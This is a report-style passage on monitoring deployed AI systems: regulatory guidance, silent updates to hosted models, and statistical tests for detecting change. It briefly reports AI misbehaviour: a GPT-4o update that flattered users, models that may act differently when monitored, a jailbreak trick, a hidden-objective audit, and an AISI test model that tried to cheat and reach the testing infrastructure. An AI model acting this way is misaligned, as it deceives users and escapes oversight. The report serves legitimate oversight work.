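In April 2026 the agencies replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It sets no minimum frequency for monitoring. The frequency depends on the model's nature, on new data and methods, and on the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its influence on the bank's decisions. The inventory now covers models "under development or in use", so a bank can remove a model from the list on the day the bank retires it.

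The new guidance is also weaker and narrower. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They excluded generative AI and agents because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The accounting firm KPMG reports that the agencies plan to request information about AI models, including generative AI and agents.

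Under the agencies' guidance, a bank that considers a model immaterial may need only to monitor the model's performance and the conditions under which it could become material. This approach would suit a standby model, which has little influence until the main one fails and may then determine every decision. The agencies do not mention standby models, so this is an inference.

The agencies attribute the changes to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, but give no figures on what the yearly reviews had cost or found. There is a reasonable case for tailoring, because reviewing a trivial model every year takes experts away from important ones. But reviews at fixed intervals can catch a model that everyone has forgotten, which reviews based on materiality would miss unless somebody remembered to reassess it.

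### Plans that an auditor can check

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) advises both agencies and the auditors who examine them, and lists five monitoring practices. An agency should plan its monitoring, set an acceptable range of drift, record the results and any corrections, reassess whether the system is still useful, and decide under what conditions it may use the system more widely. Each practice comes with questions for the auditor to ask and evidence to collect. For drift, an auditor would ask whether the agency based its range on a risk assessment, then read the monitoring plan and interview the staff.

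GAO wants the frequency of monitoring to suit each use and to reflect the impact of a wrong output. For example, it says software that recognises images of an object may need fewer checks than software that detects phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into revealing passwords). Objects look much the same from year to year, while fraudsters change their tactics to avoid detection. This example illustrates only the speed of change, not the impact of an error. Tumours also look much the same over time, but a patient can die if a system misses one. GAO leaves agencies to weigh the two considerations.

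GAO also tells agencies to consider metrics for deciding when to retire a system. A model trained on 2019 traffic might have been of little use in 2020, when the pandemic reduced traffic. An agency could review an idle system this way, since laws, budgets and working conditions can change while nobody is using it.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US standards agency released in January 2023 and was revising in 2026, is voluntary and applies to any organisation. Its central part, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), describes outcomes under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. These five bear most directly on monitoring after release:

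- **GOVERN 1.5:** The organisation plans how it will monitor and review its risk management process, assigns responsibilities and decides how often to hold reviews.
- **GOVERN 1.7:** It has procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely".
- **MEASURE 2.4:** It monitors the functionality and behaviour of the system and its components "when in production".
- **MANAGE 2.4:** It can replace, disengage or deactivate a system whose performance or outcomes do not fit the intended use, and staff understand who is responsible for doing so.
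- **MANAGE 4.1:** It carries out a monitoring plan that includes user feedback, appeals, overrides, incident response, recovery, changes to the system and decommissioning.

GOVERN 1.5 concerns the organisation's procedures for managing risk. A hospital could review these procedures every quarter without measuring its model's accuracy. MEASURE 2.4 concerns the AI system itself.

MANAGE 2.4 addresses the decision to turn a system off, which someone still has to make after a drift test raises an alarm. NIST's companion Playbook, in the copy at myctrl.tools, suggests turning a system off when it reaches the end of its life, when its risks exceed what the organisation tolerates, or when the organisation lacks the capacity to fix it.

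NIST doesn't intend the framework as a checklist and leaves the timing to each organisation. The Playbook text at myctrl.tools describes continuous monitoring as tracking problems "in real-time or at a specific frequency", so a yearly check counts as continuous.

### Event logs and working systems

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024) adopted it unchanged as India's national standard. NIST compared a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001 with its own framework and matched GOVERN 1.5 to the clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment. The match supports the narrower reading of GOVERN 1.5, in which the organisation reviews how it handles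 risk.

The standard also has controls for operating and monitoring a system and for recording event logs. According to the compliance company ISMS.online, an organisation must decide in which phases of a system's life to record events. Aviso Consultancy gives examples of what the logs can include, such as the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. An organisation should keep the logs for as long as the system's intended use requires, subject to its own data retention rules and any legal requirements.

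Cyberday's *A.6.2.8*, a guide from another compliance company, interprets the logging control more strictly. It calls for logging throughout a system's operational deployment, to record activity whenever the system is "in an active state". These two phrases lead to different results for a standby model, which is deployed but not active. A log kept throughout deployment can show that someone changed the model's files or access rights while it was on standby. If logging covers only active periods, there will be no entries from that time, and a reader can't tell whether nothing happened or nothing was recorded.

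Statement 38 of the Australian Government's technical standard for AI in government lists twelve criteria for systems in operation, numbered 128 to 139, under the heading "Agencies must". Agencies must test a system periodically after deployment and ensure that its operators know when, why and how to intervene. They must also monitor performance, drift, errors, computing resources, misuse, security, costs and compliance. The security criteria include ensuring that the supplier doesn't use the agency's data to improve its own products.

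Some of the criteria would help with systems that are idle or little used. Criterion 133 covers redundancy and failover, the arrangements for switching to a backup when the main system fails, so it gives agencies a reason to test a standby model. Under criterion 135, agencies should look for missing data, for example by checking whether some groups are not using the system, so they would investigate an absence of use. But Statement 38 doesn't mention inactive systems, and an agency could meet both criteria by examining only systems in regular use.

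Its requirements on timing and performance are as unspecific as NIST's. *Monitor*, the Australian Government's introduction to this part of the standard, describes continuous performance evaluation as part of effective monitoring. But criterion 128 requires testing "periodically" without fixing a period, and criterion 130 requires agencies to monitor drift against "pre-defined metrics" that they define themselves.

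### What practitioners told NIST

In 2025 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked people who work with AI systems what made monitoring difficult. It held three online workshops in April and May, one for 33 people from federal agencies, one for 26 invited outside experts and one for 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. Rao and colleagues, who published the results in March 2026, put the total at more than 250, although the workshop figures add up to 216. About 200 were outside experts. The researchers also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted workshop remarks and passages from the papers by topic.

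Their report lists difficulties but does not show how common each one is. The organisers worked from notes instead of recordings, and the report doesn't give the number of people who raised each problem. The table shows the main difficulties in each of the six monitoring categories.

| Category | What it measures | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Few reliable correct answers; no agreed baseline or threshold for action; drift that is hard to detect |
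| Operations | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines; hidden labour costs |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Little knowledge of who the users are and what they want; feedback forms that mainly unhappy users fill in |
| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Models that may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; rules that change and vary between places |
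| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people and society | No settled measures of benefit; harms spread too thinly to appear in incident reports; openly released models that nobody can withdraw |

Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion in the workshops than in the papers and had the longest list of gaps. Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored. Security received more attention in the papers, perhaps because researchers can study many attacks without access to a working service and its users.

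Other problems affected every category. Developers often don't know how customers are using their models, and customers can't see the training data. In one exercise that Rao and colleagues describe, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without access failed. Companies can't always share more information, because activity logs can contain personal data that they aren't allowed to pass on without consent.

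Some organisations don't know which systems they should be monitoring. Employees may use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer provides an approved tool. Suppliers also add AI features to existing products, and customers have to work out how to monitor each feature before it goes into use.

Attendees also said that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring tools if customers won't pay for them, and that companies gain little from reporting incidents. Skilled staff are hard to find, and human reviewers are expensive and may not keep up with a busy system. One attendee complained that getting approval for a study involving users can take months, even if the study is exempt from full ethical review.

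Better guidance would solve only some of these problems. A common format for incident reports would help companies compare failures, and an agreed list of what to log would help auditors. But companies would still have a reason not to publish failures that their competitors could exploit.

### Who should monitor, and how often

Workshop attendees also disagreed about, or had no answer to, some basic questions, including who should do the monitoring, who should fix the problems it reveals, and how to avoid leaving users to check every output. They wanted outside evaluators to have a lasting role, because outside tests often happen only once.

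The 2011 bank guidance had a workable answer to the first of these questions. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to expect suppliers to monitor their models and share the results. Banks were also to monitor the models themselves, using their own outcomes, and to prepare for a supplier ending support for a model. A hospital and the provider of its sepsis model could divide the work in the same way. The provider can compare results across many hospitals, and each hospital can check whether the model works for its own patients. The arrangement fails if the provider keeps its results secret, and a hospital may have too little bargaining power to prevent that.

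How often to monitor was just as unsettled. "Does continuous really mean continuous?" one attendee asked. Others asked whether the passage of time or particular events should prompt a new evaluation. The 2011 guidance used both, with a review every year and a new validation after any material change to the model. Using both helps because each covers failures that the other can miss. A hospital can plan a test for the day its diagnosis codes change, but only a regularly scheduled check is likely to reveal a gradual change in its patients.

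The amount of evidence also limits how often a check is worthwhile. A department that reviews five cases a week would take 34 weeks to collect the 170 or so checked answers needed in the language-model experiment described earlier, and its weekly accuracy figures would mostly reflect chance. It could still send a probe every minute to check whether the system was answering. A monitoring plan therefore needs a separate frequency for each measurement, because a single frequency would be too slow for some and too fast for others.

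### What the guidance covers when a system is idle

The next table compares the guidance, with the original wording where it bears on inactive or retired systems.

| Source | Who monitors | What | How often | Inactive or retired systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | The bank, independent reviewers and suppliers | Data, code, overrides and outcomes | According to risk, with a review "at least annually" | Inventory includes "recently retired" models |
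| GAO, 2021 | The agency, with auditors checking its work | Performance, drift and continued usefulness | Set for each use | Metrics for "when to retire the system" |
| NIST, 2023 | People whom the organisation appoints | The system, its components and its risks | The organisation decides | Procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out"; monitoring "when in production" |
| ISO/IEC 42001, 2023 | The organisation | Operation, performance and events | The organisation chooses when to log | In Cyberday's interpretation, logging when "in an active state" |
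| Australian Government, Statement 38 | The agency | Twelve criteria, from drift to cost | Tests "periodically" | No mention |
| Rao and colleagues, March 2026 | Open question | Six categories | Open question | "should re-evaluation stop if the model is de-deployed" |
| Federal Reserve, April 2026 | The bank | Performance as products, clients and markets change | According to the model and its materiality | Inventory covers models "under development or in use" |

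None of these passages directly addresses a system that is deployed but serving no requests. Where the guidance calls for continuous monitoring or monitoring throughout the life cycle, a reader can reasonably infer that idle periods count, because an idle system has not reached the end of its life. But a hospital that turned its sepsis model off from April to July could argue that the model was not "in production" during those months and that the hospital had no duty to check anything until the restart.

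Rules on retirement apply only once somebody decides to retire a system, so they don't cover one that falls out of use without such a decision, for instance when the one doctor who relied on it changes jobs. That system may keep its access to patient records for years.

An inventory is the most practical way to find idle systems. NIST's framework recommends one, and the 2011 bank guidance described its contents, including each model's actual or expected use and the date of its last update. If an organisation recorded both expected and actual use, a system that should handle 50 requests a day and has handled none for a month would stand out. The organisation could then decide whether to test it, store it safely or remove its access.

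### Goals without thresholds

The workshops are evidence that existing guidance is not enough. One attendee described "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know which commercial tools anyone had assessed, or what to do after a monitor detected something unusual. These complaints came two years after NIST released its framework and fourteen years after American banks received their guidance.

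Part of the difficulty may be that useful methods exist in other fields under other names. A paper included in Rao and colleagues' review suggests this. The history of drift detection supports it, since control charts came from factories and the population stability index came from banks. A guide that translated existing methods for hospitals or government agencies might help more than another list of principles.

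Translation wouldn't supply the missing thresholds, though. GAO tells agencies to set an acceptable range of drift but doesn't say how wide it should be. One agency could do this by investigating when its population stability index reaches 0.1, and another by waiting until it reaches 0.5. An auditor could ask to see the risk assessment behind each figure but would have no standard figure to compare them with.

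The main reply is that suitable measures depend on the use. Rao and colleagues list this as a barrier to standard methods, and several papers in their review agree that the right measures vary with the sector and setting. It would be strange to allow a system that detects sepsis the same error rate as one that recommends films, because a missed case of sepsis can kill a patient. Universal thresholds can also go wrong by ignoring sample size, as the fixed bands of the stability index do.

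This reply is a convincing argument against one number for every system, but it does not explain why there is so little guidance on how an organisation should choose its own. Standards bodies could ask each organisation to write down, before release, the largest decline it will accept, the false alarm risk it can tolerate, the number of checked cases it expects to have, and who must act on an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method already uses the first two as settings. GAO comes closest, because it asks for an acceptable range and a record of corrective action.

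The reply is also weaker for the timing of checks than for accuracy. From 2011 to 2026, American bank supervisors recommended the same maximum interval between checks for models that approved loans, priced securities and estimated losses, while letting each bank choose its tests. A standard for AI systems could likewise set a maximum interval, with shorter ones for riskier uses. This would burden small organisations, especially those with many minor systems. But it would also cover idle systems, which produce no user complaints and no new errors to count.

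## From 2023: hosted models that change unannounced, and the scheduled tests that reveal it

Regular checks matter even more when a system depends on a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's computers and is used over the internet. The hospital that stored its sepsis model in April still had the same file in July. Suppose it had also built a tool that summarises patients' notes with a hosted language model. By July the supplier could have changed that model several times without telling anyone, while the hospital's software kept requesting it under the same name.

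### What can change behind a name

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) group the possible changes into three layers. The first is the model itself, whose weights the supplier can replace after more training or quantize (store as less precise numbers to save memory and money). The second layer surrounds the model and includes the system prompt (standing instructions that accompany every request), the safety filters, the tools, and the routing that decides which server handles a request. The third is the product, since a supplier's own chatbot may behave differently from its API, the connection that customers' software uses. Hardware can also affect the output, because chips round numbers differently and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks.

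In *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), version drift means that the supplier delivers the same model differently under the same name, and product drift means that the supplier has replaced or removed the model. A replacement can go unnoticed because the replies look normal, while a removal causes an error only when somebody calls the model. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, although Amazon's hosting service listed it until September 10. A standby system that called the model through Anthropic would have stopped working in April, and its owner might not have found out until the main system failed.

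Some suppliers announce such changes. The Chinese company DeepSeek served ten releases under the name deepseek-chat over nineteen months and recorded them in its release notes. Customers who want stability can often choose a name that the supplier ties to one version. All nine suppliers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offered dated or otherwise versioned names. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request was the one in the supplier's published safety tests. The reply may include a version name, but the supplier provides that name itself.

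### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known evidence of such change comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. In one test, the models had to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime and were told to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The average length of GPT-4's replies fell from 821 characters to fewer than four, because the June version usually skipped the reasoning and just answered "No".

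In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model would score 100% if it always answered "prime" and zero if it never did. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version usually did the divisions needed to check. They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that there was no sign it had lost an ability.

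In a revised version of Chen and colleagues' study, which adds 500 composite numbers, accuracy still fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on an evenly split test, so the June result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation. The March result fits it less well, perhaps partly because they had left out composites with a factor below 30, which are the easiest to recognise.

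Whether a model has lost an ability or only changed its behaviour matters more to how a customer fixes the problem than to the damage it does. Chen and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to solve 50 programming problems. The share of its answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, apparently because the June version put extra quotation marks around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that nobody had checked whether the code inside the marks was correct. If it was, a customer could fix the problem by removing the marks, but until then any software that ran the answers directly would have failed.

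The same update made GPT-4 safer in one respect. It directly answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions in June, down from 21% in March. When the researchers added a well-known trick for getting round its restrictions, it answered 31% in June, down from 78% in March. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

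The study is also limited as evidence of unannounced change because OpenAI offered the March and June versions under separate labels, so the researchers knew they were testing two different models. However, OpenAI kept old versions for only a few months, so customers could postpone an update but not refuse it.

### Failures that suppliers' own tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, within days of releasing it. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to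 the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Most results were good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the measured results instead. It had also begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A monitor that relied on the same ratings might have scored the update as an improvement.

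OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. The company later admitted that its release notes had said too little about the changes.

Anthropic's problems later that year came from the computers that ran its models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three overlapping faults:

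- **Routing:** From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how the company spread traffic made it worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%.
- **Corrupted output:** From August 25, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words probable. A few users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
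- **A compiler bug:** New code, also from late August, exposed an old bug in the software that translates programs for Google's chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable next word from consideration.

Anthropic gave request shares only for the routing fault. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. This is higher than the share of requests because each person sends many messages. Some people were affected much more than others because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. The share of requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, so a customer testing through Google would have had almost no chance of seeing the fault.

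Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like ordinary complaints. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent. Its evaluations had missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were on. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

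### Further cases in 2026

It happened again the next spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. In two of them, the company reduced the default amount of reasoning on March 4 and told the model to write shorter replies on April 16. It reversed both after users complained or wider tests showed a drop in quality.

The remaining change affected only sessions that had been idle. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. On March 26 Anthropic began clearing old reasoning when someone returned to a session after more than an hour, to make resuming faster. The software should have done this once, but a bug made it clear the reasoning at every later turn, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated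 code reviews and several kinds of test. Engineers needed more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on April 10.

A probe that opened a new session each time would have passed, however often it ran. So would a probe sent through the API, which the bug didn't affect. To catch the bug, a tester would have had to start a task in Claude Code, leave it for over an hour, and then continue for several turns. Few test plans include a wait that long, though many users leave a session idle over lunch.

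Researchers have reported changes in other hosted models, though the strength of the evidence varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under one API name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The supplier can point that name at new versions, so the result shows the risk of using such names but doesn't show that a fixed version changed.

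*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) examines a dated version of GPT-4o, released in August 2024. An effect that averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers consider an unannounced update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the test software could also produce eight results of exactly zero, and nobody outside OpenAI can rule out either explanation.

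*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found a more selective change in a model between June and August, although the model's name stayed the same. One component of its bias halved while another did not change, and the model began refusing two questions about veterinary care. It reasoned before answering in 59% of the June runs and in all of the later ones. The weights may not have changed, since a supplier can change how much a model reasons without retraining it.

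### What a set of probes can detect

Customers can detect changes without waiting for complaints or a supplier's explanation by sending probes, the scheduled test requests described earlier. They pick a fixed set of prompts from their own work, send them with the same settings each time, and keep the raw replies, the date and the model name. The probes should go through the same product, account and hosting service as real requests.

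The answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the customer needs to measure the usual variation first. *A Calibrated Instrument* notes that Chen and colleagues asked the same version the same questions again and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. Repeating the questions on one afternoon isn't enough. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) found that every tested chatbot's answers differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. Routing, updates or fresh web search results could explain this. A two-week baseline would include more of that variation.

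With more probes, the customer can detect smaller declines. If a model answers a share p of n probes correctly, chance typically moves the measured share by one standard error, the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At 95% correct and 400 probes, this is 1.09 percentage points. A fall to 90% is about 4.6 standard errors, which chance alone would cause less than once in 10,000 tests. With 50 probes, one standard error is 3.08 points, and the same fall is only about 1.6 standard errors. A hospital that raised the alarm whenever the model failed five or more of 50 probes would get a false alarm in about one test in ten.

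These figures assume that the hospital knows the true starting rate. If it has only one earlier run of the same size, the fall is only 2.7 standard errors with 400 probes and less than one with 50. They also assume that the probes are independent. Asking 40 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 400 questions once each, because a model that fails a question will probably fail it again a minute later.

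Even 400 probes would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in its early weeks. The fault sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, so it would have affected about three of the 400. If all three answers had been wrong, the score would have dropped by less than one standard error. In the worst hour, the score could have dropped by as much as 15 points, which even 50 probes would have shown clearly. The actual drop would have been smaller, since many of the affected replies were probably still right.

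If the hospital's tool got better at summarising X-ray reports and worse at summarising drug allergies, the total score might not change, as with the Drift Detection Method. In the moral-judgment study, one component of bias halved and another didn't change, which is a good reason to score each kind of task separately. Separate scoring requires more probes, because each group needs enough of them, and it makes a chance false alarm more likely.

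### Comparing the text of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to test whether two sets of replies could have come from the same model, which works even for the many tasks that have no single correct answer. The tester collects about ten replies to each of 20 or 25 prompts, both from the service under test and from a trusted reference, such as weights that the developer has published. To look for change over time, the tester can use earlier replies from the same service as the reference.

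The test then lines up pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same token. If replies match less often between the sets than within them, the two sources probably differ. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can pool the replies, shuffle them into two new sets many times, and count how often a gap that large appears.

In simulations with known changes, such as quantization or a hidden watermark, the test detected a typical change 77.4% of the time. It also detected fine-tuning, a short round of further training, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. It was much worse at detecting a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, one of the mildest forms of quantization.

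In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (individual model services) at nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit on one set of prompts cost a dollar or less. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and on one task its version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; the paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company.

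A difference in the distribution of replies doesn't necessarily mean that the replies are worse. On programming problems, the distance between two services' reply distributions was only moderately related to the gap in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test on unofficial resellers of well-known models and found one whose GPT-5 replies differed from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. It warns that passing doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the real model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

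### Cheaper tests that use a single token

Comparing whole replies every hour is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper test that requests only one token. It uses the log probabilities that some services return for the five to twenty most likely tokens. The test sends the prompt "x" repeatedly, averages each token's log probability, and compares the averages with earlier ones. The values fluctuate because a server processes several customers' requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic, but averaging removes most of this noise. Almost any change to the model's weights slightly shifts every token's probability, so the prompt doesn't need to be related to the change.

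Most services don't return token probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, did. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they therefore worked out how to get a similar result from ordinary replies. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model should always choose the most likely token. For a few prompts, two tokens are so nearly tied that the reply still varies. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two replies disappears.

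To find these prompts, the method sends many short random ones three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. It records 50 replies to each of five such prompts, and later tests need only three replies to each. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, all three replies will agree by chance a quarter of the time. This will happen on all five prompts in only about one in 1,000 tests, so it is strong evidence of a change.

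The table gives the cost of testing one model every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices. AUC measures how well a test distinguishes changed models from unchanged ones. The two papers used different sets of very small changes, so only results from the same year are strictly comparable.

| Test | Source | AUC | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 0.88 | $332 |
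| Model Equality Testing | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 0.67 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Model Equality Testing at temperature zero | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.88 | $67 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Chauvin and colleagues, 2026 | 0.9 | $2.20 |

Both new methods found changes in commercial services. The 2025 study tracked 189 endpoints for a combined 42.8 years and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. It flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no list of true changes to check against, so they counted only large and sudden shifts and probably missed small ones. Two suppliers replied to the researchers' questions without giving details, though one, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

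The 2026 study monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. On January 29, the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a different model twice its size.

These tests are too sensitive to serve as quality checks. Token probabilities can reveal a single step of fine-tuning, which may not make any answer worse. The tests are best used as Chauvin and colleagues suggest, as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. For the hospital, that investigation would mean running its 400 probes. A test that checks only one token would also miss a change that just makes replies shorter.

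A supplier can also make such tests harder. It could recognise the test queries and send them to an unchanged copy of the model, although it would risk its reputation if customers found out. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which raises the cost of a one-token test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software test reliably catches a supplier determined to deceive. Secure hardware that certifies which program it is running could be more reliable, but suppliers would have to adopt it.

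Contracts can also hinder testing. Six of the nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall studied either restrict benchmarking or have broader terms against competing products, which might cover benchmarking too. The broader terms are unlikely to be applied to a hospital checking its own tool. It is less clear whether Cohere's ban on "any other benchmarking" covers such checks, so a customer should settle this with Cohere before signing.

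### How often to test

Safety engineers have a simple formula for equipment that stands idle until an emergency, such as a backup generator. Nobody notices a fault until the next test, so the question is how likely the generator is to be broken when someone needs it:

average chance of being faulty ≈ fault rate × test interval / 2

The formula divides by two because a fault goes undetected for half the interval between tests on average. With 0.01 faults a week and a test every four weeks, the chance that an undetected fault is present at any given time is 0.01 × 4 / 2, or 2%. Weekly tests would reduce it to 0.5%.

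The formula assumes that faults occur at a steady rate and are rare enough that two seldom fall in one interval. It also assumes that every test finds any fault present, that repair is immediate, that testing causes no faults, and that emergencies are equally likely at any time. A generator meets these conditions fairly well, but a hosted model breaks several of them.

The 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years average 0.86 per endpoint a year. At that rate, a standby system that its owner tests every four weeks has about a 3.3% chance of having changed since the last test when someone needs it. Daily testing reduces this to about 0.12%. The chance of a fault is lower, because many changes do no harm. The rate is uncertain, however, as it was 2.2 a year for one hosting company, Fireworks, and changes may cluster around the launch of new models.

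The estimate is furthest off when the tests are incomplete. Suppose the probes can detect only 80% of faults, and the rest persist until a full annual review. The detectable faults contribute 0.008 × 4 / 2, or 1.6%, and the others contribute 0.002 × 52 / 2, or 5.2%. The total is 6.8%, more than three times the original estimate. Testing every day instead of every four weeks would only reduce it to about 5.3%. In this example it is better to add new kinds of probe, such as one that resumes an idle session, than to run the old ones more often.

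Repair is also slow, because the customer can't fix the supplier's model. Anthropic's six problems in 2025 and 2026 took between four days and about six weeks to fix fully. If each fault lasts a week after its discovery, the chance in the first example rises from 2% to 3%. A customer can shorten the delay by keeping another model ready, preferably from a different supplier, since one bad update from a shared supplier could disable both models.

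*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes avoiding some of the delay by treating a new model version like any other software update. The customer runs its own tests on the new version and adopts it only if it passes. This works for announced updates, as long as the supplier keeps the old version available while the tests run. It can't stop an unannounced change the supplier makes to the version already in use.

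The hospital's best schedule depends on whether it knows when it will need the system. If it plans to turn its summarising tool back on in July, it should run the full set of probes just before then. Testing in May and June would mainly give it more time to find a replacement if it needs one. It can't predict when a standby system will have to take over, so it has to test that system regularly. A one-token test every hour costs almost nothing, and the full set could run every week and after each alarm.

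## From 2024: watching for attacks, misuse and misbehaviour

The hospital's summarising tool could pass all 400 probes while a thief with a nurse's password used it to copy patients' notes, because the model itself would be working as before. Security monitoring looks for attacks like this, for people who use a system to cause harm, and for AI agents that do things their owners never authorised. Drift usually affects many cases, but an attack may involve one conversation in 100,000, and the attacker is probably trying to avoid attention.

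### Layers of checks

Organisations combine several kinds of check because each relies on different evidence. The simplest uses access and network records, which show who logged in, from where, how heavily they used the system and which other computers the system contacted. From these records, the hospital might notice that a nurse who normally requests 30 summaries a day has requested 900 in an hour, without anyone having to read a conversation.

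Ordinary security alerts can also catch a misbehaving model, even if nobody understands why it acted as it did. In one cybersecurity test that AISI describes, an error in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert, and no damage or leak followed.

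Data-loss prevention software scans what enters and leaves a system for things like passwords and patient numbers. In Statement 38, the Australian Government tells agencies to use it and to make sure that a system retrieves only data its user is allowed to see. Scanners are good at finding data with a fixed format but poor at judging meaning. Rao and colleagues cite a study of real chatbot conversations in which personal-information detectors mostly missed the sensitive content of sexually explicit stories.

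Classifiers are models trained to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. They score each prompt or reply, often quickly enough to serve as a real-time check. But a single message may contain too little evidence to classify it correctly. For example, a request for a program that tests passwords could come from a hospital's security team or from a thief.

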